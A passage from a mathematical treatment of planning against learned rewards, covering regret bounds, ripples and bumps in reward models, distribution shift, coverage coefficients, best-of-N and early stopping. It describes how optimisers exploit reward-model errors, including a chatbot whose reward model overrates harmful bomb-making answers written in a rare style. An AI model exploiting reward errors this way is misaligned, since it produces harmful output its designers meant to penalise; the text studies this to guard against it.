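If the planner's learned return is only within η of the best possible, the middle bracket is at most η and the bound grows by η. In optimistic planning, η is the gap between the highest return found and the highest upper bound. In the earlier example with |x(2)|, this gap was about 0.45 after the second round of splitting. For an approximate value function that is off by at most ε, the earlier bound gives η = 2γε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total is 2 + 1.98 = 3.98. (The amount by which a value function violates the Bellman equation gives another bound on η.)

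A similar argument applies to a planner that only improves on an existing policy. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derive a reward for every token from a language model trained on demonstrations. The reward is the token's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through training. They prove that if further training raises this learned return by m, the true return rises by at least m − 2He, where H is the number of tokens in an answer and e is the error per token. The result holds for any optimiser, global or not, because it compares the new policy with the old one, not the best one. For answers of 500 tokens and an error of 0.01 per token, though, the learned return has to rise by more than 10 before the result guarantees any improvement.

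The optimal values are also stable. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that changing the reward by at most e changes the optimal value of each state-action pair by at most e/(1 − γ). If D is the largest change, the Bellman equation gives D ≤ e + γD, because the immediate rewards differ by at most e and the discounted later values by at most γD.

The best behaviour can still change abruptly. Xu shows that when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the planner from one to the other. With the terminal reward |x(2)|, going to 2 and going to −2 are equally good. Adding 0.01·x(2) makes the planner go to 2.02, and subtracting it makes the planner go to −2.02. These endpoints are about 4 apart, but both give a true return of 0.9999. The best possible return is 1, so the regret is 0.0001 in either case.

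Xu uses such jumps to explain brittle behaviour in language models. If a reward checks only the final answer, sound reasoning and a made-up justification for the right answer can earn the same reward, and a slight extra reward decides between them. This is consistent with the bound, because if two behaviours have the same learned return but their true returns differ by 1, the learned return must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

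### A ripple in the reward

Now add a small, rapid ripple to the terminal reward of the running example:

ĝ(x) = 1 − (x − 1)² + e·sin(x/e²), with e = 0.01.

This learned reward is within 0.01 of the true one everywhere, and it has derivatives of every order, so the original maximum principle applies. But the slope of the ripple is (1/e)·cos(x/e²), which can be as large as 100. A smaller e would make the values more accurate but the slopes less accurate.

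The Hamiltonian is still pu − u²/2, so the costate and the speed are constant and the point ends at x = 2p. The end condition p = ĝ'(x) becomes

x = 0.8 + 40·cos(10,000x).

Without the ripple, the only solution is 0.8. The ripple makes the right-hand side swing between −39.2 and 40.8, completing a cycle every 0.00063 units. Each cycle contains about two solutions, so there are about 255,000 extremals, with end points from −39 to 41. Making e ten times smaller would produce a thousand times as many extremals.

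The true return is about −2,000 at either end of that range. All these plans satisfy the maximum principle exactly. About half are local maxima of the learned return. The rest are saddle points, where shifting the end point slightly raises the learned return but varying the speed on the way to the same end point lowers it.

Starting from the plan of doing nothing, gradient ascent with steps of less than about a millionth of the gradient climbs the first ripple and stops at about x = 0.00016, where the true return is 0.0003. With steps of a tenth of the gradient, which worked for the smooth reward, the first step moves the end point to 20.4, where the true return is −479.

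Shooting can do even worse. Starting from p(0) = 0, Newton's method finds the correct costate for the smooth reward, 0.4, in one step. With the ripple, the slope of the terminal reward at x = 0 is 102 instead of 2, so the first step gives p(0) = 20.4. The method then converges to an extremal that ends near x = 40.8. This extremal is a local maximum of the learned return, but its true return is about −1,999.

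The global optimum of the same learned reward has a true return of at least 0.8 − 2e = 0.78. It loses less than a millionth, because the ripple has a peak within about 0.0003 of 0.8. Even a planner that compares only the end points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2 chooses 0.8. Its grid is much too coarse to show the ripple, but this hardly matters because the ripple changes each value by at most 0.01.

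### Averaging out the ripple

*On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018) studies the general problem of finding a local optimum of a smooth function by querying only a second function, whose values are close to the first's but which may have many shallow local optima. The paper's algorithm estimates the slope by comparing the second function's value at the current point with its values at random points nearby, which amounts to following the gradient of a smoothed version of that function.

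In the running example, averaging the learned reward over random displacements with a standard deviation of 0.001 shrinks the ripple by a factor of about 10²². Averaging changes the quadratic part only by a constant, so gradient ascent on the smoothed reward goes to 0.8.

Smoothing tolerates much less error when the number of variables, n, is large. Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches a point where the true slope is at most s if the values are accurate to about s^1.5/n. Ignoring constants, a plan with 100 steps and ten action variables per step would need values accurate to about a millionth to reach a slope of 0.01. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can tolerate much more error with a reasonable (polynomial) number of queries. With unlimited queries, the tolerable error doesn't shrink as n grows.

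Many reinforcement learning methods also do some averaging. REINFORCE, which Li and colleagues use, samples random actions and makes those followed by high rewards more likely. It differentiates the policy's probabilities but not the reward, so it works for text, where the reward has no derivative. It can still stop at a local optimum of the averaged return.

### When the slopes are accurate

Suppose instead that the learned slope is within d of the true slope everywhere, so that ĝ'(x) = 2(1 − x) + δ with δ between −d and d. The end condition x/2 = ĝ'(x) then gives

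x = 0.8 + 0.4δ.

Every extremal therefore ends within 0.4d of the best end point. The true return is 0.8 − 1.25(x − 0.8)², so the regret of every extremal is at most

1.25·(0.4d)² = 0.2d².

With d = 0.1, the regret is at most 0.002. The learned reward doesn't have to be concave, and the planner doesn't have to find the best extremal, because every extremal has low regret.

Both earlier failures fit this formula. Moving the target from 1 to 2 changes the slope by 2 everywhere, and 0.2 × 2² = 0.8, which is the regret of the trip to 1.6. The ripple changes the slope by up to 100, and 0.2 × 100² = 2,000, which is the regret at the far ends of the range.

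There can be more than one extremal even when the slopes are accurate. If the ripple has the same frequency but a height of 0.00001, its slope is at most 0.1. There are still about 255 extremals, but they all end between 0.76 and 0.84.

The argument extends to any problem in which the true return is strongly concave in the plan, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least m in every direction. If d is now the largest error in the gradient of the return, a plan where the learned gradient is zero has a true gradient of size at most d, so its regret is at most d²/(2m). When the plan is measured by its end point, the running example has m = 2.5, which gives 0.2d² again. When m is small, the true return is nearly flat in some direction, and a small error in slope can move the plan a long way.

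Concavity isn't essential either. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (2021) considers statistical problems in which the true gradient leads towards the optimum from every point in a large region. The gradient computed from data only has to approximate the true one in the direction of the optimum. The paper proves that with enough data, every stationary point in the region lies close to the optimum.

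But an accurate slope for the reward doesn't always give an accurate costate. Along a fixed plan, the dynamics determine whether an error in the costate grows or shrinks backwards in time. If x' = x + u and the horizon is 10, an error of d in the final slope grows to about 22,000d in the costate at the start. If x' = −x + u, the error shrinks by the same factor.

### What general theory requires

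For nonlinear problems, results of this kind are usually local. *Strong metric (sub)regularity in optimal control* (Jork, Osmolovskii and Veliov, 2024) surveys conditions under which small errors in the equations of the maximum principle cause only small changes in an extremal. One theorem, for problems with a terminal cost, requires functions with continuous second derivatives, regular limits on the actions, and *coercivity*. With the sign convention used here, coercivity means that, to second order, any allowed change in the actions lowers the return by at least a fixed multiple of the change's squared size.

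Under these assumptions, there are constants κ and δ such that, if the errors in the equations are smaller than δ, any extremal of the altered problem within δ of the original extremal differs from it by at most κ times the errors. The terminal reward enters these equations only through its gradient in the end condition, so the relevant error is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, not the difference between their values.

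The constant κ can be very large when coercivity barely holds. An example is x' = u with a start at 0, a free end point and the reward x²/2 − u²/2 per unit of time. For a horizon T below π/2, the best plan is to stay at 0. If the learned reward adds a terminal term d·x(T), its slope is wrong by d, and solving the costate equation gives a plan that ends at d·tan T, with a regret of (d²/2)·tan T. The end point is about 1.6d for T = 1 but 14d for T = 1.5, which is close to π/2 (about 1.57), where coercivity fails.

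Coercivity always fails when H is linear in the action, as it is for the wheat trader, who buys or sells as fast as possible. Jork and colleagues give other conditions for these problems. A typical condition requires the coefficient that decides between the extreme actions to move away from zero at some minimum rate wherever it reaches zero. A small error in the reward then shifts the switching times only slightly. Suppose the trader can buy or sell 10 units a month, and the value of wheat minus its market price is rising by 2 a month. If the trader's reward overvalues wheat by 1, the trader starts buying half a month too early and loses 5 in final wealth. An error half as large would cost a quarter as much.

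The theorem covers only extremals close to the original, so it doesn't rule out bad ones further away. It also doesn't guarantee that the altered problem has an extremal nearby, which would require a stronger property, strong metric regularity. *Strong Metric Subregularity of Mappings in Variational Analysis and Optimization* (2017) proves that the weaker property, strong metric subregularity, still holds after a perturbation if the perturbation changes slowly enough around the solution. The perturbation in the end condition is the error in the slope, so its rate of change is the error in the second derivative, which is as large as a million for the ripple.

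Second derivatives also affect which extremals are local optima. *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (2019) gives conditions under which the local optima of two smooth functions correspond one to one and lie near each other. The conditions require the functions' gradients and second derivatives to be close.

Kinks can break this correspondence even when the slopes are accurate. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) give a simple example in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*. With the signs changed for maximisation, the true return is t², so t = 0 is a local minimum and gradient ascent moves away from it. The learned return is t² − a|t|, where a is the average of n random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The size of a tends to shrink as n grows, but whenever a is positive, which happens with probability 1/2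 for every n, t = 0 is a local maximum. With 10,000 data points, a is typically about 0.01 in size, so when it is positive, gradient ascent reaches the false optimum only if it starts within about 0.005 of it.

Wang and colleagues also show that the same thing happens in robust phase retrieval, a well-known problem of recovering a hidden vector from squared measurements. With infinite data, the only local optima are the correct answers. With finite data in four or more dimensions, the probability of a false local optimum stays above 0.136 however large the dataset becomes. In the running example, a kink can't create a false local optimum this way, because the true return has no bad extremal for it to turn into one.

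### Whether training controls the slopes

Learning from comparisons fits differences in value, and its training objective has no term for the reward's slope. In the running example, the ripple changes the difference between two rewards by at most 0.02, so it changes the probability of preferring one plan to another by at most half a percentage point. Even if a judge repeated the same comparison 10,000 times, the observed frequency would have a standard error of half a percentage point. A dataset of ordinary size therefore can't show whether the ripple is there. Whether a trained network has a similar ripple depends mostly on its architecture and training method.

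Researchers in *offline optimisation* face the same problem. They fit a model, called a surrogate, to the results of past experiments, for example on new materials, and then search for the input with the highest predicted value. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) starts from the premise that optimising the surrogate would be enough if it were accurate over the whole input space. This is true for a global search, by the 2e bound, but the ripple shows that it is false for gradient ascent, a common search method. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) notes that limited data often make such accuracy impossible, and studies how to train surrogates with more accurate gradients.

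One answer is to fit the gradients directly. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) cites a bound on optimisation performance that depends on the gap between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. It also describes MATCH-OPT, an algorithm based on this bound that estimates the gradient from differences in value between data points. For small datasets, the paper proposes also matching the surrogate's gradients to those of several related functions, so that the surrogate learns the structure they share.

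But differences in value determine only average slopes. If two data points are 0.1 apart and each value is off by up to 0.01, the average slope between them is off by up to 0.2. The slope at any particular point between them could be anything, and the ripple goes through about 160 cycles over that distance.

Another approach is to make the surrogate less erratic. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao and Nguyen, 2025) adds a penalty on the surrogate's sharpness to its training objective. The paper proves that reducing sharpness on the training data also reduces it on unseen data, and reports improvements of up to 9.6% on optimisation tasks. A less erratic surrogate is less likely to contain ripples, but its slopes can still be wrong, as they are in the learned reward with its target at 2, which is as smooth as the true reward.

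Smoothness does help when the values are accurate as well. Suppose the error in the reward is at most e everywhere, and the slope of that error changes at a rate of at most M. If the error has slope s at some point, it must change by at least s²/(2M) on each side before the slope can fall to zero. The total change can't exceed 2e, so

s ≤ √(2eM).

With e = 0.01 and M = 10, the slope is off by at most 0.45, and every extremal in the running example has a regret of at most 0.04. For the ripple, M is a million, so the formula allows a slope error of up to 141, and the actual error is 100. An engineer can limit how sharply a network bends, but M also depends on how sharply the true reward bends, and e has to bound the reward error at every state the planner might reach, including those with little training data.

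## Reward errors that are small only on average

These guarantees need a uniform bound on the reward error, which training can't establish. Designers test a learned reward on examples from the same source as the training data, so the test estimates the average error over that source, the *data distribution*. An error that affects one example in 2,000 hardly changes the average, and a test on 1,000 examples has a 61% chance of including none of the affected ones.

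A planner steers the agent toward states where the learned reward is highest, and the learned reward may be high there because it is an overestimate. The agent therefore visits states in different proportions from the data. This mismatch, called *distribution shift*, can turn a tiny average error into a large regret.

### A bump where data are scarce

In the running example, suppose the learned terminal reward equals the true one, 1 − (x − 1)², plus a triangular bump centred at x = −3. The bump is 20 high and 0.2 wide at the base. If 0.05% of the end points in the data lie under it, evenly spread, the error there averages 10, so the average error over all the data is 0.0005 × 10 = 0.005. This is less than the ripple's average error of 0.0064, and a global planner lost almost no true reward because of the ripple.

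Going to −3 at a steady speed has a true return of 1 − 16 − 2.25 = −17.25. The bump raises its learned return to 2.75, while the plan with the highest true return has a learned return of 0.8. A global planner therefore goes to −3, with a regret of 18.05. This is within the earlier bound, which is 40 because the uniform error is 20.

Gradient ascent starting from the plan of doing nothing earns 0.8. The learned reward has the correct slope between the end points 0 and 0.8, so ascent finds the best plan and never reaches the bump.

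This result depends on the starting plan. From a plan that ends at −4, ascent moves the end point to the right, because the true reward rises in that direction. If the steps are too small to jump over the bump, which is only 0.2 wide, the end point stops at −3. The same happens from every starting plan that ends to the left of −2.9.

Moving the bump to x = 0.4, directly in the path of the ascent from 0, does little harm. The planner stops at the bump's peak and earns 0.6 instead of 0.8. A narrow bump in a single coordinate can't take a local planner far from where it would have gone without it, but with more coordinates the error can form a long, narrow ridge.

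Suppose the point can also move in four other directions, at the same cost, and these have no effect on the true reward. In the data, x lies between −4 and 4, and each of the other coordinates is evenly spread between −1 and 1. Let m be the largest distance from 0 among the four, and let the learned reward contain the extra term

−10x·max(0, 1 − m/0.1).

This term is zero unless all four coordinates are within 0.1 of 0, which is true of one data point in 10,000. The error there is at most 40, so the average error is below 0.004. At the starting point the term is zero and the learned reward is exactly right, but its slope in the x direction is 2 − 10 = −8 instead of 2. Gradient ascent from doing nothing therefore follows the ridge to x = −3.2, where the true return is −19.2. A global planner goes to the same place.

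### When a small average error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study which data distributions rule out such failures. Their main setting has finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ. D(s, a) is the share of the data on action a in state s. With R for the true reward and R̂ for the learned one, they normalise both quantities of interest:

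average error = E_D|R̂ − R| / range R,

regret = (max J − J(π)) / range J.

Here range R is the largest true reward minus the smallest, and range J is the best true return minus the worst. A policy with a regret of 1 is the worst possible. For an error level ε and a regret limit L, the distribution D is *safe* if, for every learned reward with average error at most ε, all policies that are optimal for that reward have regret below L. D is unsafe if even one such reward has an optimal policy with regret of L or more.

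Their positive theorem applies to any D that gives every state-action pair some probability. For every L above zero, there is then an ε small enough to make D safe. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper includes an explicit condition:

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) · (range J / range R) · min D · L,

where min D is the data share of the rarest pair.

We can derive almost the same condition from the bound for uniform errors. At a pair with data share D(s, a), the error can't exceed ε·range R/D(s, a), because otherwise that pair alone would push the average above ε. The uniform error is therefore at most ε·range R/min D. Substituting this for e in 2e/(1 − γ) gives the condition above with 2 in place of √2. Fluri and colleagues show that their condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

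The condition is very strict. With 1,000 states and ten actions, the rarest state-action pair has at most one ten-thousandth of the data. Even if the data cover every pair equally, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.0007% of the reward's range. For a chatbot with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts, the average error would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

### Data that permit high regret

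In practice, how well training works determines ε. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and the state-action pairs it can visit make up less than ε of the data distribution D. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is then unsafe. The learned reward could assign the highest true reward to every pair this policy can visit and match the true reward everywhere else. Its normalised error would be at most 1 on those pairs and zero elsewhere, so the average error would be below ε. The bad policy would then collect the highest learned reward at every step, so no other policy could score higher.

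Fluri's summary applies this to a chatbot that should refuse requests for help with building a bomb. The reward model scores refusals highly and penalises harmful answers, but a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Answers in that style hardly ever appear in the training data, so the model can overrate them with almost no increase in its training error. A chatbot trained to maximise this reward may then learn to give harmful answers in that style.

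Adding examples of the neglected style doesn't necessarily help. If at least 1/ε styles are harmful (policies with regret of at least L), and no two share a state-action pair, every data distribution is unsafe. With ε = 0.01 and 100 harmful styles, at least one has no more than 1% of the data, however the designers divide it.

Fluri and colleagues also give an exact test. For each problem and each L there is a matrix M such that D is safe if and only if every entry of M·D is greater than ε·range R. The simplest case is a single choice between two actions with true rewards 1 and 0. Let q be the share of the data on the worse action. A learned reward can make the two actions look equally good by overrating the worse one by 1, which gives an average error of q, or by underrating the better one by 1, which gives an average error of 1 − q. Combining the two can't bring the average error below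 the smaller of q and 1 − q, so D is safe exactly when both are greater than ε. In larger problems M depends on the true reward, so designers usually can't compute it.

In these worst-case results, a distribution counts as unsafe if a bad learned reward exists, even if no real training method would produce that reward. Fluri acknowledges in the summary that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and presents the results as weak evidence that current techniques aren't mature enough for high-stakes uses.

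### Staying close to a reference policy

Designers often optimise the learned return minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a *reference policy*. For a chatbot, the reference policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Fluri and colleagues extend both kinds of result to penalised objectives. If D covers every pair and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalised true objective, a small enough average error guarantees that the new policy has less regret than the reference. But for any fixed error level, D is unsafe if the probability it gives to the pairs that a worst policy visits is below a threshold, which depends on the problem, the strength of the penalty and L.

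A separate theorem covers chatbots trained on comparisons and penalized by λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The training data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that is sufficiently improbable under the reference policy.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(R̂/λ). Suppose a bad answer has reference probability q and all other answers have equal learned rewards. The bad answer takes about half of the total probability if its learned reward is λ·ln(1/q) higher than theirs. With λ = 0.1 and q equal to one in a million, an overestimate that creates a lead of 1.4 is enough, and it adds only about 0.0000014 to the average error. As the bad answer gets rarer, the required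 lead grows much more slowly than the answer's share of the data shrinks.

### Coverage

The condition with min D depends on the rarest state-action pair, even if no sensible policy would visit it. *Coverage coefficients* instead compare the data with the policies that matter. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability of answer y under a policy and D(y) its probability in the data. Huang and colleagues use the coefficient

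C(π) = E_π[π(y)/D(y)],

where the average is over answers from the policy. The coefficient is 1 if the policy matches the data, and 1/D(y) if the policy always gives the same answer y.

Let ε₂ be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the data. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

E_π|R̂ − R| ≤ √C(π)·ε₂.

If π is a global optimum of the learned reward and π\* is the truly best policy, adding their two errors as before gives

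regret ≤ (√C(π\*) + √C(π))·ε₂.

Including many good answers in the data can keep C(π\*) small. C(π) depends on which answer the planner reaches, and it is very large if the data hardly contain that answer.

ε₂ is 0.26 for the bump and 0.007 for the ripple, so squaring the errors shows a difference that the plain average does not. A policy that ended at a random point under the bump would have a coefficient of 2,000. The inequality limits its average error to 11.5, and the actual average is 10. A planner that always goes to the peak has an even larger error.

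Limiting the amount of search can also limit C(π). *Best-of-N* sampling draws N answers from a reference model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. This makes any answer at most N times as probable as it is under the reference model, so if the data come from the same model, C(π) is at most N and the average error of the returned answer is at most √N·ε₂. But if N is too small, the sample may contain no good answer. Huang and colleagues prove a regret bound that reflects both effects. It is the sum of a term that shrinks roughly as C(π\*)/N and a term that grows as √N·ε₂. They also construct cases in which regret actually grows with √N.

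In the bump example, suppose the candidates are steady-speed plans with end points drawn from the data, and many of them end near 0.8. A candidate near −3 scores highest only if it ends within about 0.01 of the peak, which happens in roughly one draw in 20,000. Such a plan scores highest among 100 candidates about 0.5% of the time, among 10,000 about 39%, and among 100,000 about 99%.

No algorithm can completely avoid the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any C from 16 up to the largest possible coefficient, there is some problem for every algorithm where its regret is at least √C·ε₂/4 relative to a policy with a coefficient of at most C. Roughly, if good answers make up 1/C of the data, the learned reward can be wrong by √C·ε₂ on all of them without exceeding the permitted error. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proves similar bounds for general preference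 models, which don't assume that each answer has a single score. Its upper and lower bounds match, and both take the form of the error times a coverage coefficient.

When a task has many steps, the usual coefficient compares how often the policy visits each state-action pair with how often the data contain it, and takes the largest ratio over all pairs and steps. This ratio can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If at each of ten steps a policy takes an action that the data contain only 10% of the time, and different action sequences lead to different states, the ratio reaches 10¹⁰. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), enough data will produce a nearly optimal policy if the best policy's coefficient is finite. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. Large problems also require approximate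 value functions, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a moderate coefficient is then not always enough to evaluate even one fixed policy with a practical amount of data.

These ratios can also be too pessimistic, because they ignore how data elsewhere can limit the learned reward's errors where data are few. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a definition that considers only the errors that the chosen class of reward models can make. Suppose the learned reward can be wrong only by a multiple of x, and the data compare pairs of independent end points with a standard deviation of 1. An error of kx changes the comparison between −3 and 0 by 3k and a typical comparison in the data by about 1.4k, so the coefficient is only about 2.1, however few data lie near −3. Unlike this model, a flexible neural network can have a bump near −3, because the rest of the data may not determine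 its output there.

### Is local search safer?

TurnTrout argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that a planner that maximises a score over all possible plans has an incentive to find plans that fool the scoring rule, and doubts that anyone can make a rule robust to all such plans. A local planner considers far fewer plans, and in the bump example it did better when it started from doing nothing. One reply to the essay is that a restricted search still maximises over the remaining plans and may pick a bad one. TurnTrout accepts this risk but asks how large it is, since people usually compare only a few plans before acting. The size of the risk depends on where the search starts, what lies nearby, and whether anyone has checked the starting plan.

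Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, provide the best formal support for local search. They study policy gradient, which gradually shifts probability towards outputs with a higher learned reward, in a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. In this model, if the learned reward is wrong only on outputs that the initial policy rarely produces, training on it gives almost the same policy as training on the true reward.

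However, the permitted initial probability of these outputs shrinks exponentially with training time. For one unit of time, with reward errors of up to 1 and feature vectors of length 1, the theorem guarantees that the two policies stay within 0.01 of each other in total variation distance if the initial probability of the wrongly scored outputs is below about one in a million. For two units, the limit is about 4 in 100 billion. The bound is conservative, but longer training eventually removes the protection. In the simplest version of the model, the policy's internal score for an output grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage over the average reward. An output that starts with a probability of one in a million and has an advantage of about 1 needs on the order of a million units of time to gain most of the probability.

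This slowness also affects good outputs that are rare. Shang and colleagues prove that if a mediocre output is much more common than the best one, training on the true reward can stall near the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. They also trained four language models with 13 reward models and found that giving less weight to errors on improbable outputs didn't consistently improve predictions of which reward model would work best.

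A planner with 100 steps and ten action variables per step searches a space of 1,000 dimensions. In a space that large, errors can be rare and still be close to almost every point. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they were on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a gradient-based search found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

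They prove that in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the network's accuracy and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With mistakes on 0.05% of points, the share of the data under the bump, the bound is 0.15 in 500 dimensions and 0.03 in 10,000. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a similar bound for normally distributed points. At the same error rate, the median distance to the nearest mistake is at most 3.29 standard deviations. That is short in 1,000 dimensions, where two random points are typically about 45 standard deviations apart, although in one dimension it would be far out in the tail.

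Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real classes of images are much more concentrated in small regions than these theorems assume. Smaller changes still fooled classifiers as the resolution increased, and the cause remains an open question.

A nearby error also won't necessarily attract a planner. Gilmer's team used the correct labels to search directly for errors, whereas a planner maximizes a learned reward that is mostly right. But errors can attract the search in offline design. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes gradient ascent that starts from known designs, such as proteins or robot bodies. When valid designs form a thin region in a high-dimensional space, overestimates can lead the search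 to designs that score well in the model but are poor or even invalid.

Learned dynamics cause a similar problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that gradient-based planners often propose action sequences unlike any in the training data, and these lead to states where the model predicts badly. To reduce this, *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks gradients through the model's state inputs but keeps those through its action inputs. This removes the factor ∂F/∂x, which carries the costate back one step.

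If the designers know the true return of the starting plan and can measure that of the final plan, they can keep whichever is better. This protects global and local planners equally well, provided that trying the final plan isn't dangerous. Checking only the starting plan is not enough. In the ridge example, the learned reward for doing nothing was exactly right, but following the slope of the learned reward led the planner to a plan with a true return of −19.2.

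*Safe policy improvement* methods start from a policy with a known record and limit the changes to it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that keeps the original policy's behaviour for every state-action pair that appears in the data fewer than a set number of times. With 10,000 data points, about five lie under the bump, so a threshold of 100 would rule out going there. The data requirement provides this protection without local search, so the planner can still search globally among the remaining choices.

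In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) instead collect new data as the policy changes. They prove that the policy improves steadily if each update stays within a suitable neighbourhood of the current policy. Small updates keep the distribution shift small because the reward and dynamics models learn from data collected under the current policy.

Without new data, a planner can stop optimizing early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, represent a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The return is a linear function of these frequencies, so the true and learned rewards each have a direction in which return rises fastest. If the angle between the two directions is at most θ, any move less than 90° − θ from the learned direction also raises the true return. As the planner reaches the limits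 of the frequencies a policy can achieve, it has to turn further from the learned direction. With θ = 60°, it should stop once it has to turn by 30°. This avoids a fall in true return but may miss further improvements. The designers need an upper limit on θ to use this rule, and a small average error on the data doesn't provide one, because the angle gives rarely visited pairs the same weight as common ones.

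## Experiments: what happens when planners search harder

A planner that keeps improving its plan for a learned reward often gains true return at first and then loses it again. In the running example, this happens when the learned reward has its target at 2. Gradient ascent from standing still, with steps of a tenth of the gradient, produces these plans:

| Steps | Speed | End point | Learned return | True return |
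|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| many | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The learned return rises at every step, but the true return peaks after the first. Larger systems have shown the same pattern. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, cite a 2019 case from Boney and colleagues in which the true return fell during planning while the return predicted by a learned model stayed high. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied language models optimised for a learned reward, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The larger model's score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Karwowski and colleagues published their stopping rule in 2023. More recent experiments measure how often a longer search does harm, and some compare kinds of planner.

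### Which systems use costates and which use Bellman equations

A *world model* is a neural network trained to predict how a scene will change when an agent acts. *Gradient planning* scores a plan's predicted outcome and backpropagates the score through the world model to the actions, which computes costates. Sampling planners only compare the scores of different plans. The most common is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which draws many action sequences at random, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. *Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) instead averages the sampled sequences, giving more weight to the better ones. Neither CEM nor MPPI uses costates or a Bellman equation.

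Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps. As a control problem, the state is the partly denoised image and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. A learned reward scores only the finished image, so the reward is terminal. Training methods such as DRaFT and Adjoint Matching carry the gradient of that reward back through the denoising steps ("adjoint" is another name for the costate). Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO work like REINFORCE and need the reward's value but not its gradient.

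Actor-critic methods such as DDPG train a critic network to satisfy the Bellman equation and an actor network to choose actions that the critic rates highly. *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) removes the critic. Its algorithm, HAC, learns the dynamics, runs the current policy forward for a few steps in the learned model, computes the costates backwards, and adjusts the policy to increase H. HAC still produces a policy, although the costates come from individual trajectories. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) removes the policy as well and learns a fixed sequence of actions.

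SQDF, introduced in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), combines the two approaches. It starts from a Bellman equation with a penalty for moving away from the original image generator. Solving this equation exactly takes too much computation, so SQDF approximates the value of a partly denoised image by the reward of the finished image predicted from it. It then follows the gradient of that value, which approximates the costate without a backward pass through the remaining denoising steps.

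| Method | Costates | Bellman equation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient planning | yes | no |
| DRaFT, Adjoint Matching | yes | no |
| HAC | yes | no |
| SQDF | approximate | approximate |
| DDPG and other actor-critic methods | no | yes |
| CEM, MPPI | no | no |
| DDPO | no | no |

### Errors in the dynamics and errors in the reward

Many of these systems learn the dynamics as well as, or instead of, the reward. A plan can then disappoint for two reasons. Let f be the true dynamics and f̂ the learned ones, and write J(f, r) for the return of the chosen plan under dynamics f and reward r. The amount by which the planner overestimates its plan is

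J(f̂, r̂) − J(f, r) = [J(f̂, r̂) − J(f, r̂)] + [J(f, r̂) − J(f, r)].

The first bracket is the error caused by the dynamics. An experimenter can measure it by carrying out the plan and scoring the real outcome with the learned reward. The second bracket is the reward error, and measuring it requires the true reward.

Replanning helps much more with errors in the dynamics than with errors in the reward. In the running example without the movement penalty, suppose the model is x' = u/2, so it underestimates every movement by half. The planner sets u = 1, which the model predicts will bring the point to the target at 1. The point actually finishes at 2, where the terminal reward is 0, even though the planner used the exact reward. If the planner checks the position at t = 1, when the point is already on the target, it stops the point there. If the dynamics are correct but the learned target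 is at 2, checking the position changes nothing, and the point still ends at 2.

### Longer searches with a world model

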